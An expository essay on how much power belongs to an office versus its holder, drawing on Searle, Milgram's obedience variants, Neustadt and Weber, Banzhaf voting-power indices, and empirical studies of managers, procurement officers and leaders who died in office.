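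These rules build on one another, so that certain sounds count as an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, and making certain promises counts as entering a contract. Searle calls the rights, duties, permissions and the like that come with a status "deontic powers". The American president, for example, may veto a bill and must report to Congress on the state of the union. Someone who recognizes such a duty has a reason to act regardless of what he feels like doing, just as a lecturer who has promised a talk has a reason to get out of bed.

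In Searle's view, people create a status by representing it as already existing, as when a chairman ends a meeting by declaring it over. They then have to keep representing it for it to last. Introducing someone to an audience as the president helps to maintain the presidency, and Searle thinks this is why the Russian revolutionaries wanted "comrade" to replace the old forms of address. A status doesn't always need a formal rule. If a group of friends won't decide anything until Sally arrives, they have made her something like their boss. Searle connects this to Weber's concern with legitimacy, and observes that dictators, who look all-powerful from outside, are desperately insecure because they can't take acceptance for granted.

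The philosopher Barry Smith objected that whole communities can be wrong about a status. He imagined a forger who floods Albania with fake dollars that everybody there takes for real. Conversely, Albanian shopkeepers could reject a genuine but damaged dollar as a fake. Searle replied that people collectively accept the criteria for being a dollar, and the forgeries don't meet them. Jan Almäng, in *Legal Facts and Dependence on Representations*, thinks this reply is correct but incomplete, because the damaged dollar meets every criterion and its owner still can't buy anything with it.

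Almäng therefore separates a status from the function that normally goes with it. A thing has the status if it fits a general description that people accept, but it has the function only if people treat that particular thing as having it. Under a further rule, whatever has the status ought to have the function, but it may not. If the council appointed Ben at a meeting with too few members, he has the function of head without the status. If the staff changed the locks on a properly appointed head and took orders from her deputy, she would have the status without the function. Almäng also allows for cases with no general description to satisfy, and cites Augusto Pinochet, who became president of Chile in 1974 because people accepted his claim rather than because he met a legal condition.

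So the claim that an office's powers last only while people recognize them needs some qualification. As long as people in general still accept the ordinance, the bar owner has a duty to obey it, even if he holds it in contempt and the inspector does nothing. But whether the bar closes depends on what the particular people who deal with it do.

### An ordinary man gives the orders

Psychologists have tried to measure how much obedience depends on who is giving the orders. In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram recruited members of the public for what he described as a study of learning at Yale University. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another person, the "learner", an electric shock for every wrong answer, one step stronger each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) used the original data sheets to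 compare the many versions of the experiment. The following versions are relevant to how the position of the person giving orders affects obedience.

| Who directs the shocks | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The experimenter, in the room (standard version) | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The same, but the learner mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| An apparent fellow volunteer, whom nobody has put in charge | 4 of 20 (20%) |
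| An apparent fellow volunteer, whom the experimenter has put in charge | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Nobody in the room; the experimenter has left a phone number | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| One experimenter, while a second sits in the learner's chair | 13 of 20 (65%) |

In Milgram's experiments, 65 percent of volunteers went to the maximum shock when a scientist gave the orders, and 20 percent did when an ordinary man took his place. The two men didn't say the same things, though textbooks often cite these figures as proof that people obey the scientist's position. After the experimenter was called away, the ordinary man, who was Milgram's accomplice, only suggested raising the shocks, and the volunteer was free to choose. Haslam and colleagues found that 12 percent of people went to the end in versions where nobody explicitly directed them to increase the shocks, against 49 percent in the others. They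 conclude that the missing instruction probably explains the 20 percent figure better than the man's lack of standing does.

They also point to the 55 percent who continued to the highest shock level for an ordinary man whom the experimenter had put in charge, and suggest that earlier writers overrated the legitimacy of the person giving orders. That seems to go too far. The experimenter, who was entitled to delegate, had given this man the job of choosing the shock levels, and that is how a person with no special qualities comes to fill a position. The difference between 55 and 20 percent could reflect the delegation, the explicit instructions, or both, and with twenty people in each group it amounts to seven volunteers.

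The last row of the table is better evidence about position. Two experimenters in identical coats waited with the volunteer for a learner who never came, then tossed a coin to decide which of them would take the learner's place. At 150 volts the one in the chair demanded to be let out, and the other ordered the volunteer to go on. Thirteen of twenty volunteers went to the end, about the same proportion as when the learner was a stranger. Milgram compared the man in the chair to a king in a dungeon. But an experimenter in the chair could still have authority. In another version an ordinary man ordered the shocks while the experimenter sat in the chair, and all twenty volunteers stopped as soon as the experimenter protested.

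These experiments don't measure the authority of an office very directly, because a scientist in a laboratory has no statute, files or right of appeal behind him. Many volunteers also suspected a trick. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, report that in 18 of the 23 versions, those who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who didn't. People may also follow a scientist because they care about science. Across four online studies, *Engaged followership and toxic science* (2022) found that willingness to carry out harmful instructions depended partly on how people saw the cause they were serving. Still, the experiments show that a stranger can get a great deal of compliance from people who know only the role he is playing.

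### What a president can order

The presidency of the United States is a harder test, because its formal powers are enormous and the people who carry out the president's orders have powers of their own. Richard Neustadt, who had worked on Harry Truman's White House staff, described the problem in *Presidential Power* (1960). Truman expected that his successor, General Eisenhower, would sit at the desk and say "Do this! Do that!" and that nothing would happen. In 1958 an aide told Neustadt that Eisenhower still reacted with shocked surprise when his decisions were not carried out or were carried out wrongly.

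Neustadt concluded that "'powers' are no guarantee of power" and that a president's real power is the power to persuade. Department heads answer to Congress for their budgets and are bound by the statutes that created their posts, so a president has to convince them that what he wants is also what their own responsibilities require. In the political scientist Fred Greenstein's summary of the argument, formal powers give a president "vantage points" for bargaining, and he also draws on his reputation among politicians and his standing with the public.

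Neustadt did find some presidential orders that people carried out at once. Truman dismissed General MacArthur in 1951, and MacArthur gave up his command. Truman ordered the seizure of the steel mills in 1952, and Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock in 1957 to enforce school desegregation. In each case, people were certain the president himself had spoken, his meaning was clear, the order was public, its recipients had the means to carry it out, and they thought he had a right to give it. These five conditions resemble Barnard's four, and belief in the right to command is only one of the five. Neustadt also thought these orders were painful last resorts. Truman dismissed MacArthur after failing to control him, and the Supreme Court soon undid the steel seizure.

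William Howell, in *Power without Persuasion*, disputes the view that presidential power consists of persuasion. He argues that presidents regularly make policy alone over loud objections. His examples include the Louisiana Purchase, the Emancipation Proclamation, Roosevelt's internment of Japanese Americans and Kennedy's creation of the Peace Corps. Waterman (2024), in *The initiator or responder in chief?*, asks why presidential power has grown if it consists of persuasion, which has become much harder since the 1960s.

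Howell's examples are good evidence that presidents can often skip the bargaining, but they don't show that presidents can do without other people's compliance. Roosevelt's order depended on soldiers to move families into camps, and the soldiers obeyed. Lincoln's proclamation declared enslaved people free across the rebelling states in 1863, but most became free in practice only when the Union army arrived. Compliance may also answer part of Waterman's question. If the staff who carry out orders accept more of them without argument than they used to, a president's power can grow while his ability to win over Congress declines.

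### Whose power it is

If all this is right, the power of an office consists largely of what many other people are ready to do. That power could still belong to the officeholder, since a person's own power can depend on others. A rich woman can buy a house only because sellers accept money, but the purchasing power is still hers. A prophet's power is highly personal, even though it depends completely on his disciples.

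Disciples follow a particular prophet, but a contractor stops work for whoever heads the permit office. Ana, who heads the office, doesn't own her power the way a rich woman owns her money. One can therefore estimate how much of an officeholder's power belongs to the position by replacing the person and keeping the same staff, files and rules. When Ben takes over from Ana, whatever compliance he gets in his first week comes with the post. Any further cooperation Ana earned by visiting flooded building sites on Sundays was personal to her.

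A defender of the reductive account can accept this and reply that the power still lies in people, only in several hundred of them instead of one. If the clerks, contractors and judges all stopped cooperating, the office would indeed be as powerless as Kapp. But none of them has the power in question. A clerk can lose a file and a contractor can ignore an order, yet neither can grant a permit, and they never meet to grant one together. And, as with Rex's subjects, one can't describe what they are ready to do without mentioning the post.

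Someone who thinks an office is only a way of organizing people can reply that millions of children are ready to leave out biscuits for Father Christmas, and one can't describe that readiness without mentioning him, but it doesn't follow that he exists or has any power over biscuits. The comparison is fair, but somebody can use people's readiness to obey an office, for example by signing a letter that stops work on a building. Facts about obedience don't settle whether this makes the office more than a way of organizing people, which is the general question about reduction.

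Dismissing Ana, the head of the permit office, would remove very little of the office's power. A council that wanted to end that power would have to get the clerks, contractors and judges to stop treating the head's signature as valid, usually by repealing the ordinance.

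## How much depends on the office and how much on the officeholder

Ana refused the rooftop bar because its only staircase was too narrow. Suppose the building code gives no figure and says only that an escape route must be "adequate for the expected number of guests". Ana once watched a crowd come down a smoke-filled stairwell, and she wants the stairs to be 120 centimetres wide. Ben used to manage a restaurant and would have accepted 100. Neither would be breaking the code, and the clerks, contractors and judges would accept either decision. But whether the bar gets approved depends on which of them handled the application.

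### What the code leaves open

The council could replace "adequate" with a number, as many codes do, but then a roof with six tables would need the same staircase as a roof with a dance floor, and somebody would soon ask for an exception. H. L. A. Hart thought every general rule eventually runs into this problem. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It plainly covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. The people who wrote the rule didn't think about toy cars and may not have known what they wanted done about them, so whoever applies the rule has to choose.

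Weber saw a reason why this work falls to somebody below the rule-maker. In the translation that Hurst reprints, he writes that an authority with the legal power to regulate a matter by decree may do so only in the abstract, and may not issue a separate command for each case. Someone must still apply the abstract rule to a particular staircase. Weber was contrasting modern offices with rulers who handed out privileges one by one.

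Shortage of time also creates discretion. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the American political scientist Michael Lipsky described police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal directly with the public as having more cases than they can handle, vague or conflicting goals, and clients who mostly can't go elsewhere. So they ration their effort by making people wait, taking the easy cases first, and sorting clients into rough types. Lipsky argued that these routines add up to the policy that citizens actually experience. If a traffic officer has time to stop one speeding car in fifty, the way he picks that car is the speeding policy on his road, regardless of the statute.

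Adding rules doesn't always make decisions depend less on the officeholder. A table of required widths would take the staircase decision away from Ana. But an inspector with a nine-hundred-page code can find a violation in almost any old building, and the more violations there are to find, the more it matters whose building he visits.

The ordinance gives the discretion to the office, so Ben has all of it from his first morning, but he decides how to use it. Even Weber, whose model stresses impersonal rules, noticed how much that choice can matter. *Authority and Power in Bureaucratic and Patrimonial Administration* (Rudolph and Rudolph, 1979) describes Weber's unfinished report on the military hospitals where he volunteered in the First World War. He found that well-educated volunteer nurses handled patients better than the average professional because they varied their approach from one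 man to the next.

### The expert and the master

A superior could in principle check every choice Ana makes, but Weber doubted that this works when the subordinate knows the subject and the superior doesn't. In his essay on bureaucracy he compared a political master facing trained officials to a dilettante facing an expert, and he thought it made little difference whether the master was the voters, a parliament or a king. He considered absolute monarchs the weakest of all. Frederick the Great's angry decrees about abolishing serfdom in Prussia came to nothing because his administrators treated them as an amateur's passing ideas. Weber added that the old Russian czars could seldom achieve anything lasting that their bureaucracy disliked.

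Weber distinguished two kinds of knowledge that officials have. One comes from technical training, such as knowing how fast a crowd can descend a staircase. The other comes from the work itself, such as knowing which contractor always cuts corners and what the office decided in a similar case in 2009. Administrators protect both through secrecy, which he thought they tend to extend far beyond what their tasks require. To counter this, he wanted parliaments to have the right to question officials and call their own experts. He considered the capitalist entrepreneur the only outsider who was a match for a bureaucracy, and only within the entrepreneur's own line of business.

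A successor can learn much of this from files and training, but not what nobody wrote down, and that kind of knowledge can give power to people with hardly any formal authority. The French sociologist Michel Crozier, in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964), described the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly, where rules fixed nearly everything in the working day except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance men could repair the machines, and the blueprints and repair instructions tended to disappear from the plant. Production workers and supervisors therefore had to stay on good terms with the maintenance men. Rudolph and Rudolph think Weber's model misses this side of organizations almost completely, because it describes who has authority but leaves out the power that people inside use for their own purposes.

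Yet the maintenance men did not have to be remarkable. Any mechanic who took a job there would have found the same machines breaking down and the same instructions missing. Much of what looks like an individual's power inside an organization therefore belongs to a position, though one that appears on no organization chart.

### What a seat is worth

We can calculate how much power the rules give to a seat on a board that decides by voting. A seat matters when its vote changes the result. The usual measure is named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who proposed a version of it in 1965 while criticizing weighted voting in legislatures. The British psychiatrist and geneticist Lionel Penrose had published essentially the same idea in 1946, but Felsenthal and Machover show in their history of the subject, *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), that hardly anyone noticed.

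The Banzhaf index of a seat is the fraction of all possible combinations of the other members' yes and no votes in which that seat's vote decides the outcome. With n members, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways.

Suppose a planning board has five members with one vote each, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. For any one member, the other four can vote in 16 ways. Her vote decides the result when exactly two of them are in favour, which happens in six of the 16, so each seat has an index of 6/16, or 0.375.

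Now suppose the chair controls a second seat, whether through a standing proxy, a member who works for her, or an AI system that takes her instructions. She casts two votes, and the three independent members can vote in 8 ways. Her two votes decide the outcome when one or two of the three are in favour, which happens in 6 of the 8 cases. An independent member's vote decides the outcome only when the chair's two votes are on one side and the other two independent members are on the opposite side, which happens in 2 of 8 cases.

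| Seat | Five independent members | Chair controls a second seat |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 6/16 = 0.375 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Second seat | 6/16 = 0.375 | 0 for its own member |
| Each of the other three | 6/16 = 0.375 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

The board's rules still give the second seat one vote in five, but its power has moved to the chair, whose index has doubled. The three independent members have each lost a third of theirs, although their seats have not changed. If the chair gained control of a third seat, her index would be 1 and theirs would be 0, because their votes could never change an outcome. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787, had a similar fear that the representatives of each large state would vote as a bloc and have power out of proportion to their numbers. Felsenthal and Machover point out that his concern about blocs was sound in general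 but did not fit his example, because with the numbers of 1787 the power of each state's bloc would have been almost exactly proportional to its size.

The indices on the planning board added up to 1.875 before the chair took over the second seat and 1.5 afterwards, so the members do not share a fixed amount of power. Many users of the index still divide each figure by the total to get percentages. An independent member's share then falls from 20 percent to about 17, which makes his loss look half as large as it is. The percentages can even show a loss where a member has gained power. Felsenthal and Machover compare a board where three members must all agree with one where any three of four members suffice. A member's index is 0.25 on the first board and 0.375 on the second, but her share of the total falls from a third to a quarter. The undivided index is better because it measures how often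 her vote matters.

The calculation treats every combination of votes as equally likely, as if the members tossed coins. Members don't really vote this way, but the assumption is suitable for studying the seat rather than its occupant, because it requires no knowledge of who will sit on the board or what they will vote on.

Having power also differs from getting one's way. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, defines power as the ability to force an outcome and success as getting what one wants. He gives the example of a slave who always happens to want what his master wants, and so is completely successful but has no power. Penrose had found a formula that connects the two on a voting board. Under the coin-toss assumption, a member's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half her index. For the five independent members that is about 69 percent. After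 the chair takes over the second seat, her side wins seven times in eight and each independent member's side wins five times in eight. The member she controls always votes as she does, so he wins as often as she does and would appear from the voting record to be one of the board's two most influential members.

Extra power can even reduce success. Suppose three members of a board must choose a site for a library, and if each votes for a different site, the chair's choice wins. The chair prefers the station, then the park, then the harbour. The second member prefers the park, then the harbour, then the station. The third prefers the harbour, then the station, then the park. Everyone knows that the chair will vote for the station. If the second member votes for the park, the vote will split three ways and the station, her last choice, will win. So she joins the third member in voting for the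 harbour, which is the chair's last choice. Without his casting vote, she would have had less reason to abandon the park. Robin Farquharson described this paradox in 1969. According to Braham, who averaged over all the strict rankings the three might have, a chair with a casting vote gets his way less often than the ordinary members do when everyone votes strategically. The paradox disappears if members may also be indifferent between two sites, which suggests that real chairs have little reason to worry about it.

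### Should an index know what the members want?

Members of real boards have opinions that other people know. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, complained that power indices either ignore what the governments in the Council of Ministers want or account for it in ways that give unstable results. Other critics built indices that include preferences, and in 2005 the *Journal of Theoretical Politics* published an exchange on whether that makes sense.

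Both sides discussed a case in which a federal government can pass a law if at least one of two provinces agrees. The Banzhaf index is 3/4 for the government and 1/4 for each province. But the government can offer either province almost nothing and tell it that the other will accept if it refuses. A province that cares only about what it receives will accept. The critics conclude that the provinces have practically no power, since neither would ever use its vote to refuse.

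Braham and Holler (2005), in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, argue that a measure of someone's power must leave out what that person wants, because including it confuses being unwilling with being unable. They imagine Robinson Crusoe on his island with a solar-powered laptop on which he can watch a Wagner opera. He can't stand Wagner and will never watch it, but it would be absurd to say that he is unable to. On their view, power is a capacity like the solubility of salt, which a grain of salt has even if it never touches water. The US Congress has the power to override a president's veto by a two-thirds majority even under a president who never vetoes anything. They conclude that a measure of power should consider only which moves the rules make available and what results from them.

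In their reply, *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Napel and Widgrén (2005) grant that power is about possible outcomes and has nothing directly to do with how much anyone enjoys them. They object that one can't tell which outcomes a person can bring about without asking how others will respond, and that others respond to what they believe the person wants. What Muammar Gaddafi could buy with Libya's oil money depended on what foreign governments thought he would do with imported chemicals and machine parts, so he could do more when he changed his aims or appeared to.

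They also attack a concession by Braham and Holler. If a man has a phobia so severe that he can't take a lift, Braham and Holler would remove taking the lift from the list of things he can do, but they would keep it on the list if he avoids lifts because he is dieting. Napel and Widgrén answer that strong dislikes shade into phobias with no clear boundary, so counting one and ignoring the other is arbitrary. This is a fair point about borderline cases, though most dislikes are clearly not phobias.

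They also criticize the Banzhaf index for having the same formula as one that engineers use to measure how important a part is to a machine's reliability. They set this beside Weber's definition of power, which is about people who realize their own will against resistance. The criticism has some force if one wants to know how much power a particular governor or dictator has. But the resemblance is an advantage for studying the seat, because a seat's place in the rules, like a valve's place in a pipe, stays the same when whatever fills it is replaced.

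The two sides are partly measuring different things, but the planning board example shows that they do disagree. If the chair holds a proxy for the second seat, its member has no vote to cast, and both sides can agree that he has lost his power. If he simply admires the chair and always follows her, then on Braham and Holler's view he still has his 0.375 and chooses not to use it. Replacing him would distinguish the two cases, because his successor might not admire the chair but would still be bound by a proxy written into the board's rules. An intermediate case is harder for Braham and Holler. Suppose the chair can dismiss the second member at will. He can vote against her at any one meeting, so an analysis of that vote should give him his full power. But if he does vote against her, he will be replaced within days. Over a year of meetings he has very little power, partly because of the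 rules and partly because of what he and the chair want.

Some preference-based indices equate a member's power with how close the board's decisions come to his preferences, which gives a high score to anyone who happens to agree with the majority. Nurmi, in *Aspects of Power Overlooked by Power Indices*, concludes that in some circumstances such indices mislead as badly as the classic ones. Napel and Widgrén also reject that kind of index, and theirs measures how sensitive the outcome is to what a member does.

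### Changing the person and keeping the post

The index doesn't measure how well a member uses the seat. Replacing officeholders at random would show how much they matter, but real replacements aren't random. A city may send its best manager to its worst office, or to its best one, and voters throw out presidents during recessions. Economists have found several ways around this problem.

Fenizia (2022), in *Managers and Productivity in the Public Sector*, studied the Italian Social Security Agency, which processes claims for pensions, unemployment insurance and other benefits and moves its managers between local offices. When a manager moves, the old office keeps its staff, clients and backlog, so one can compare how an office performs under different managers and how a manager performs in different offices. Her quarterly data cover each office from 2011 to 2017. She measures productivity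 as the number of claims an office processes, weighted by complexity, divided by its available staff time.

Fenizia found that a manager whose talent is one standard deviation higher raises an office's productivity by 10 percent. (In a bell-shaped distribution, someone one standard deviation above the average is better than about 84 percent of the others.) That is a lot, given that she notes public-sector managers generally have limited means of dismissing, promoting or rewarding anyone. The gain comes mainly from older workers retiring when a more productive manager takes over. If an office of 22 people handles the same number of claims after two of them leave, its productivity is 10 percent higher, though it grants no more pensions.

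Procurement shows more closely how much discretion rules leave. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) covers 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. A federal law governs all the larger purchases, and the auctions in the study follow a strict procedure. The procurement officer writes an announcement that describes the goods and sets a maximum price, a deposit for bidders and any other conditions. A commission, whose review the officer directs, then rejects applications that don't fit the description. After that the officer can do little, because suppliers bid anonymously and the lowest bid wins. But in 22 percent of cases only one supplier passes the review, and it gets the contract at the maximum price. An officer can therefore in effect set the price of a printer by describing it so narrowly that only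 one firm sells it.

Best and colleagues could separate the officer's effect on prices from the organization's because officers change employers often and many organizations work with several officers. If a school pays 8 percent less for the same paper after it switches from one officer to another, and a hospital that makes the opposite switch pays 8 percent more, the difference very probably comes from the officers. To compare similar goods, they used the text of the contracts to sort purchases into narrow categories. They got similar results when they looked only at medicines, where the quality hardly varies.

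Best and colleagues found that officers and organizations together account for 39 percent of the variation in prices in Russian public procurement, with each responsible for about half of that share. If the worst quarter of buyers became as good as a buyer at the 75th percentile, Russia would save around 12 percent of its procurement spending, or 10 billion dollars a year. The 39 percent figure is uncertain, and a 2018 draft had put it at 60 percent. Such estimates can easily be too high because an officer with only a few purchases can look very good or very bad by luck. The published version corrects for this.

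For some goods and in some periods, Russia favoured domestic manufacturers by paying winning bidders only 85 percent of their bid if they supplied foreign goods. Best and colleagues found that this rule cut prices by 12 percent where the least effective quarter of buyers applied it, but by only 0.7 percent where the most effective quarter did. For some of the best buyers, prices rose. Their explanation is that ineffective buyers attract few bidders, so encouraging local firms adds useful competition, whereas effective buyers already have plenty of bidders and lose some foreign ones. Because the rule's effect depended on who applied it, it is hard to separate the saving due to the rule from the saving due to the people.

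### Leaders who died in office

Heads of state aren't rotated among countries, so Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used deaths in office to study leaders' effect on economic growth. Among the national leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they identified 57 who died of natural causes or in accidents while in power and for whom there were enough data. They excluded assassinations, which may be related to the state of the economy. Natural and accidental deaths generally aren't, so a change in growth after one can be attributed to the change of leader.

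They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after. If leaders make no difference, these two averages will still differ somewhat by chance. Jones and Olken therefore asked whether they differ more than usual. In their model the ratio of the variation around deaths to the ordinary variation is

J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ)/σ²

where T is the number of years in each period (five), σ is the normal year-to-year variation in growth (about 6 percentage points), ρ says how similar a leader is to his predecessor, and θ is the effect on annual growth of a leader who is one standard deviation better. They measured J at 1.312. If successive leaders are unrelated, so that ρ is zero, then θ comes to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. A country that grows at 3.5 percent instead of 2 doubles its income in about 20 years instead of 35.

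Growth did not change on average after a leader's death, but it rose sharply in some countries and fell sharply in others. China's economy grew by 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent a year after him. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who died in a plane crash in 1986, and then grew by 2.4 percent a year. Individual cases like these are suggestive at best. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated each leader's contribution to growth and found few that were statistically distinguishable from zero.

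The effect that Jones and Olken found comes from autocracies, where a better leader adds about 2.1 points to growth. It was strongest where there were no political parties or no legislature. In democracies they found no effect on growth. They take this as support for Weber, who expected individuals to matter where no bureaucracy or tradition constrains them. The finding for democracies is less certain because it rests on only 22 deaths, and it could have another explanation. When a prime minister dies, a colleague from the same party usually takes over with much the same policies, so democratic leaders may matter a good deal without their deaths changing growth. In the formula, ρ and J are then both close to 1 even if θ is large.

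Changing the rules about who may hold an office can change its results, even if its powers stay the same. Otero and Muñoz (2022), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, studied a reform in Chile that changed how public hospitals choose and pay their chief executives. Deaths in the hospitals fell by about 8 percent. Higher pay and bonuses didn't explain the drop. The reform replaced older doctors who hadn't studied management with younger executives who had, and the improvement came from the hospitals whose new heads had that training. One can credit the lives saved to the new executives or to the rule that selected them. Weber would readily have credited the rule, since he counted technical qualifications among the features that define an office.

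### What the percentages leave out

Best and colleagues found that individual officers account for about a fifth of the variation in prices between purchases in Russian procurement. This doesn't mean that a fifth of procurement depends on the officeholder, because factors common to all purchases can't explain differences between them. Every officer in the study works under the same federal law, which accounts for none of the measured variation, yet without it no officer could sign a contract. Similarly, if Russia trained and examined its officers so strictly that they all behaved alike, the individual share would drop to almost nothing, although each officer would still have the same decisions to make.

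Asking what share of an office's results is due to the office is therefore a bit like asking what share of a field's area is due to its length. We can say how much the areas of several fields differ because their lengths differ, but the answer depends on which fields we compare. Similarly, neither Ana nor the office can grant permits without the other. Whether this counts against the office having power of its own is a philosophical question that we can't use the percentages to settle.

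The studies also measure performance, which is different from power. Suppose a procurement officer steers contracts to her cousin by writing the specifications to fit his products. Her colleagues object, but he gets the contracts at the maximum price. She has a great deal of power in Weber's sense, since she carries out her own will despite resistance, yet she would appear in the data as an ineffective buyer because she paid so much. Her case is probably not typical, since Best and colleagues found that their measures of corruption did not predict who paid high prices, but price alone would not distinguish her from an incompetent buyer.

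Evidence from the deaths of leaders has a similar problem, because a leader's effect on growth doesn't measure his power. Machel nationalized the land because he wanted to, which took power. But he didn't want the economy to shrink by 7.7 percent a year, so its shrinking doesn't show that he could get his way. A large effect on growth shows that a lot depended on the person, whether or not he controlled the effect. It would also be a mistake to infer from the lack of an effect that a leader had no power. A president who could change everything but likes the country as it is and leaves it alone will have no measurable effect.

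Measuring an officeholder's power in Weber's sense requires knowing what she wanted, who resisted and what happened. No statistical agency collects that information. Neustadt asked Eisenhower's aides which of the president's decisions people had actually carried out. This gave him only a handful of anecdotes, but they were about power in Weber's sense.

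## Whether an office's power is only the power of people

Neustadt could ask what a president wanted and whether people did it, but nobody could study the presidency itself that way, because the presidency doesn't want anything. To many people this settles the matter. An office has no power of its own, they say, and "the power of the office" is shorthand for the power of certain people. But someone who holds this reductive account could be making any of three claims:

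- An office cannot exist without people (the dependence claim).
- What people do fully explains what an office does (the explanation claim).
- Only people can have power (the bearer claim).

The dependence claim is hardly controversial. If everybody in Ana's city vanished overnight, the ordinance would have no force and there would be no permit office. This doesn't show that the office's power is only the power of people, though arguments for the reductive account often proceed as if it did. A fire can't burn without fuel, but where it spreads also depends on the wind. Similarly, a burst pipe that ruins the files will slow down the permit office for months, however hard the staff work.

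Even together, the dependence and explanation claims don't establish the bearer claim. A traffic jam can begin because one driver brakes and each driver behind brakes slightly harder. The drivers' actions explain everything about the jam. Yet the jam travels backwards along the road while every car in it moves forwards or stands still, so it has a property that no car has. An office's power might be like the jam's backward motion, or it might be like the jam's weight, which is only the sum of the cars' weights. Showing which requires a further argument.

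### Weber's individualism

Weber is usually cited for the explanation claim. He held that action, in the sociological sense, exists only as the behaviour of individual human beings, because only they attach meaning to what they do. He conceded that it may be convenient or even indispensable to treat a state or a company as a person with rights and duties for legal purposes. But he held that sociologists must treat such bodies as "solely the resultants and modes of organization" of what particular people do, and that there is no collective personality that acts.

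Weber supported this with a comparison to biology. A physiologist can describe what a cell contributes to the body but can't ask the cell why it does so. With human groups, we can also find out the members' motives. He thought it useful, even necessary, to begin by describing what a king or an official does for the group as a whole. The danger is forgetting that this description is preliminary and treating the group as a thing, a mistake known as reification. In his view, a state exists only to the extent that people will probably act in certain ways, and stops existing when that probability disappears. Events without a meaning, such as burst pipes, still count in his explanations as conditions that people respond to. His own example is a medieval flood on the North Sea coast that set off migrations.

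But Weber also thought that people have ideas of offices and states, and that these ideas often have a decisive influence on what they do. They think of a state partly as something that exists and partly as something they ought to obey. He observed that even a thief takes account of the criminal law, by stealing in secret. By the same reasoning, a bar owner who builds at night with the lights off is taking account of the permit office. Weber said that sociologists could invent new words for their own concept of the state, though this would be pedantic, but they couldn't leave out the idea of the state that people act on.

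Hilbert (1987), in *Bureaucracy as belief, rationalization as repair*, argues that Weber's account of bureaucracy can be read as a description of ideas that people hold and that make the arrangement legitimate in their eyes. In Hilbert's view, the usual reading, which treats the account as a description of how modern organizations are built, does what Weber warned against. On Hilbert's reading, Weber is reporting a belief when he writes that people owe obedience to an impersonal order, and whether the belief is true hardly matters to the analysis. This makes good sense of the passages on legitimacy, but it fits less well with the fixed salaries, the files and the ban on owning one's post, which someone who did not share the beliefs could check.

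Weber's individualism reduces a group to what people do, but doesn't tie it to particular people. Under his definition, an organized group with a chief or a staff continues to exist after every member has been replaced, provided that somebody will probably go on enforcing its rules. He remarked that he had framed the definition to include this case.

Explanations in terms of individuals aren't always the best ones, even if they are always available. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam asked why a square peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch wide won't go through a round hole one inch across. A physicist could in principle calculate the path of every particle, but a more informative explanation is that both objects are rigid and the peg measures about 1.3 inches from corner to corner. That explanation also covers pegs made of other particles. Similarly, "the permit office refused, and the city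 enforces refusals" explains why the bar didn't open, and would do so whichever clerk had looked up the address. A defender of the explanation claim can accept this as a point about convenience. Weber could accept it too, since his individualism is a rule about how sociologists should work, not about who or what can have power, and he expressly left lawyers free to follow a different rule.

### A will, and somebody at the top

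Weber's definition of power is a better basis for the bearer claim, because it requires a will, which an office seems to lack. But Weber chose that definition to suit his purposes, and he left the will out of his definition of authority. He added only that authority requires one person who successfully issues orders to others.

Weber's remarks about chiefs suggest whose will it might be. The staff below the chief get their posts by appointment and examination, but the chief gets his by election, by succession, or by owning the business. A minister or a president needs no technical qualification, and Weber concluded that such people are officials only in a formal sense, so the top of a bureaucracy is never purely bureaucratic. The short introduction *Max Weber: On Bureaucracy* explains that the staff are a means of ruling, so somebody has to decide on policy and, if necessary, back the staff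 up with force. If Ana takes instructions from the city manager and he takes them from the council, the chain has to end with people who decide what they want. On this view the office is those people's tool and has no power over anyone itself.

But the chief's post is an office too. When Weber exempts the chief from the requirement of appointment, he says that the chief's authority also consists of a sphere of competence. A president can order what she wants only within the limits of her office, so the chain of instructions always leads up to someone who holds an office. The chain may not even end with a living person. Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, left Boston and Philadelphia a thousand pounds each to lend to young married craftsmen, with instructions that covered two hundred years. Generations of managers carried out his wishes, and the last of the money was distributed in the 1990s.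 Yet as apprenticeships disappeared, fewer people qualified for the loans, and the managers in Boston put part of the fund into a trade school. Franklin's case supports Weber in that, although written purposes can direct an office for a long time, somebody eventually has to decide what to do about a situation the writer didn't foresee.

### Powerful people without their posts

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills describes a small group of Americans who "set up and break down jobs for thousands of others". He asks readers to imagine the hundred most powerful of them cut off from the institutions they run, from the people and money at their command, and from the newspapers and broadcasters that report on them. He thought these men would be powerless, and concluded that power doesn't belong to a man as a personal quality.

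Mills's thought experiment shows that these people's power depends on their positions, but not that the positions have the power. A pianist also depends on a piano to give a concert, but the pianist is the one who gives it. Offices depend on people too, and neither dependence settles which of them has the power.

Some of the power also moved with the people. According to Mills, in the first decades after the American Revolution the same men moved easily between the top roles in politics, business and the army. The textbook *Sociocultural Systems* notes that the elite of Mills's time also exchanged personnel among its leading institutions, and that its members joined the same clubs and married into one another's families. A retired general who joins the board of an arms company no longer commands troops, but he still has contacts at the Pentagon. Mills's hundred men would probably have lost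 most of their power, though some would have been back in important posts within a year.

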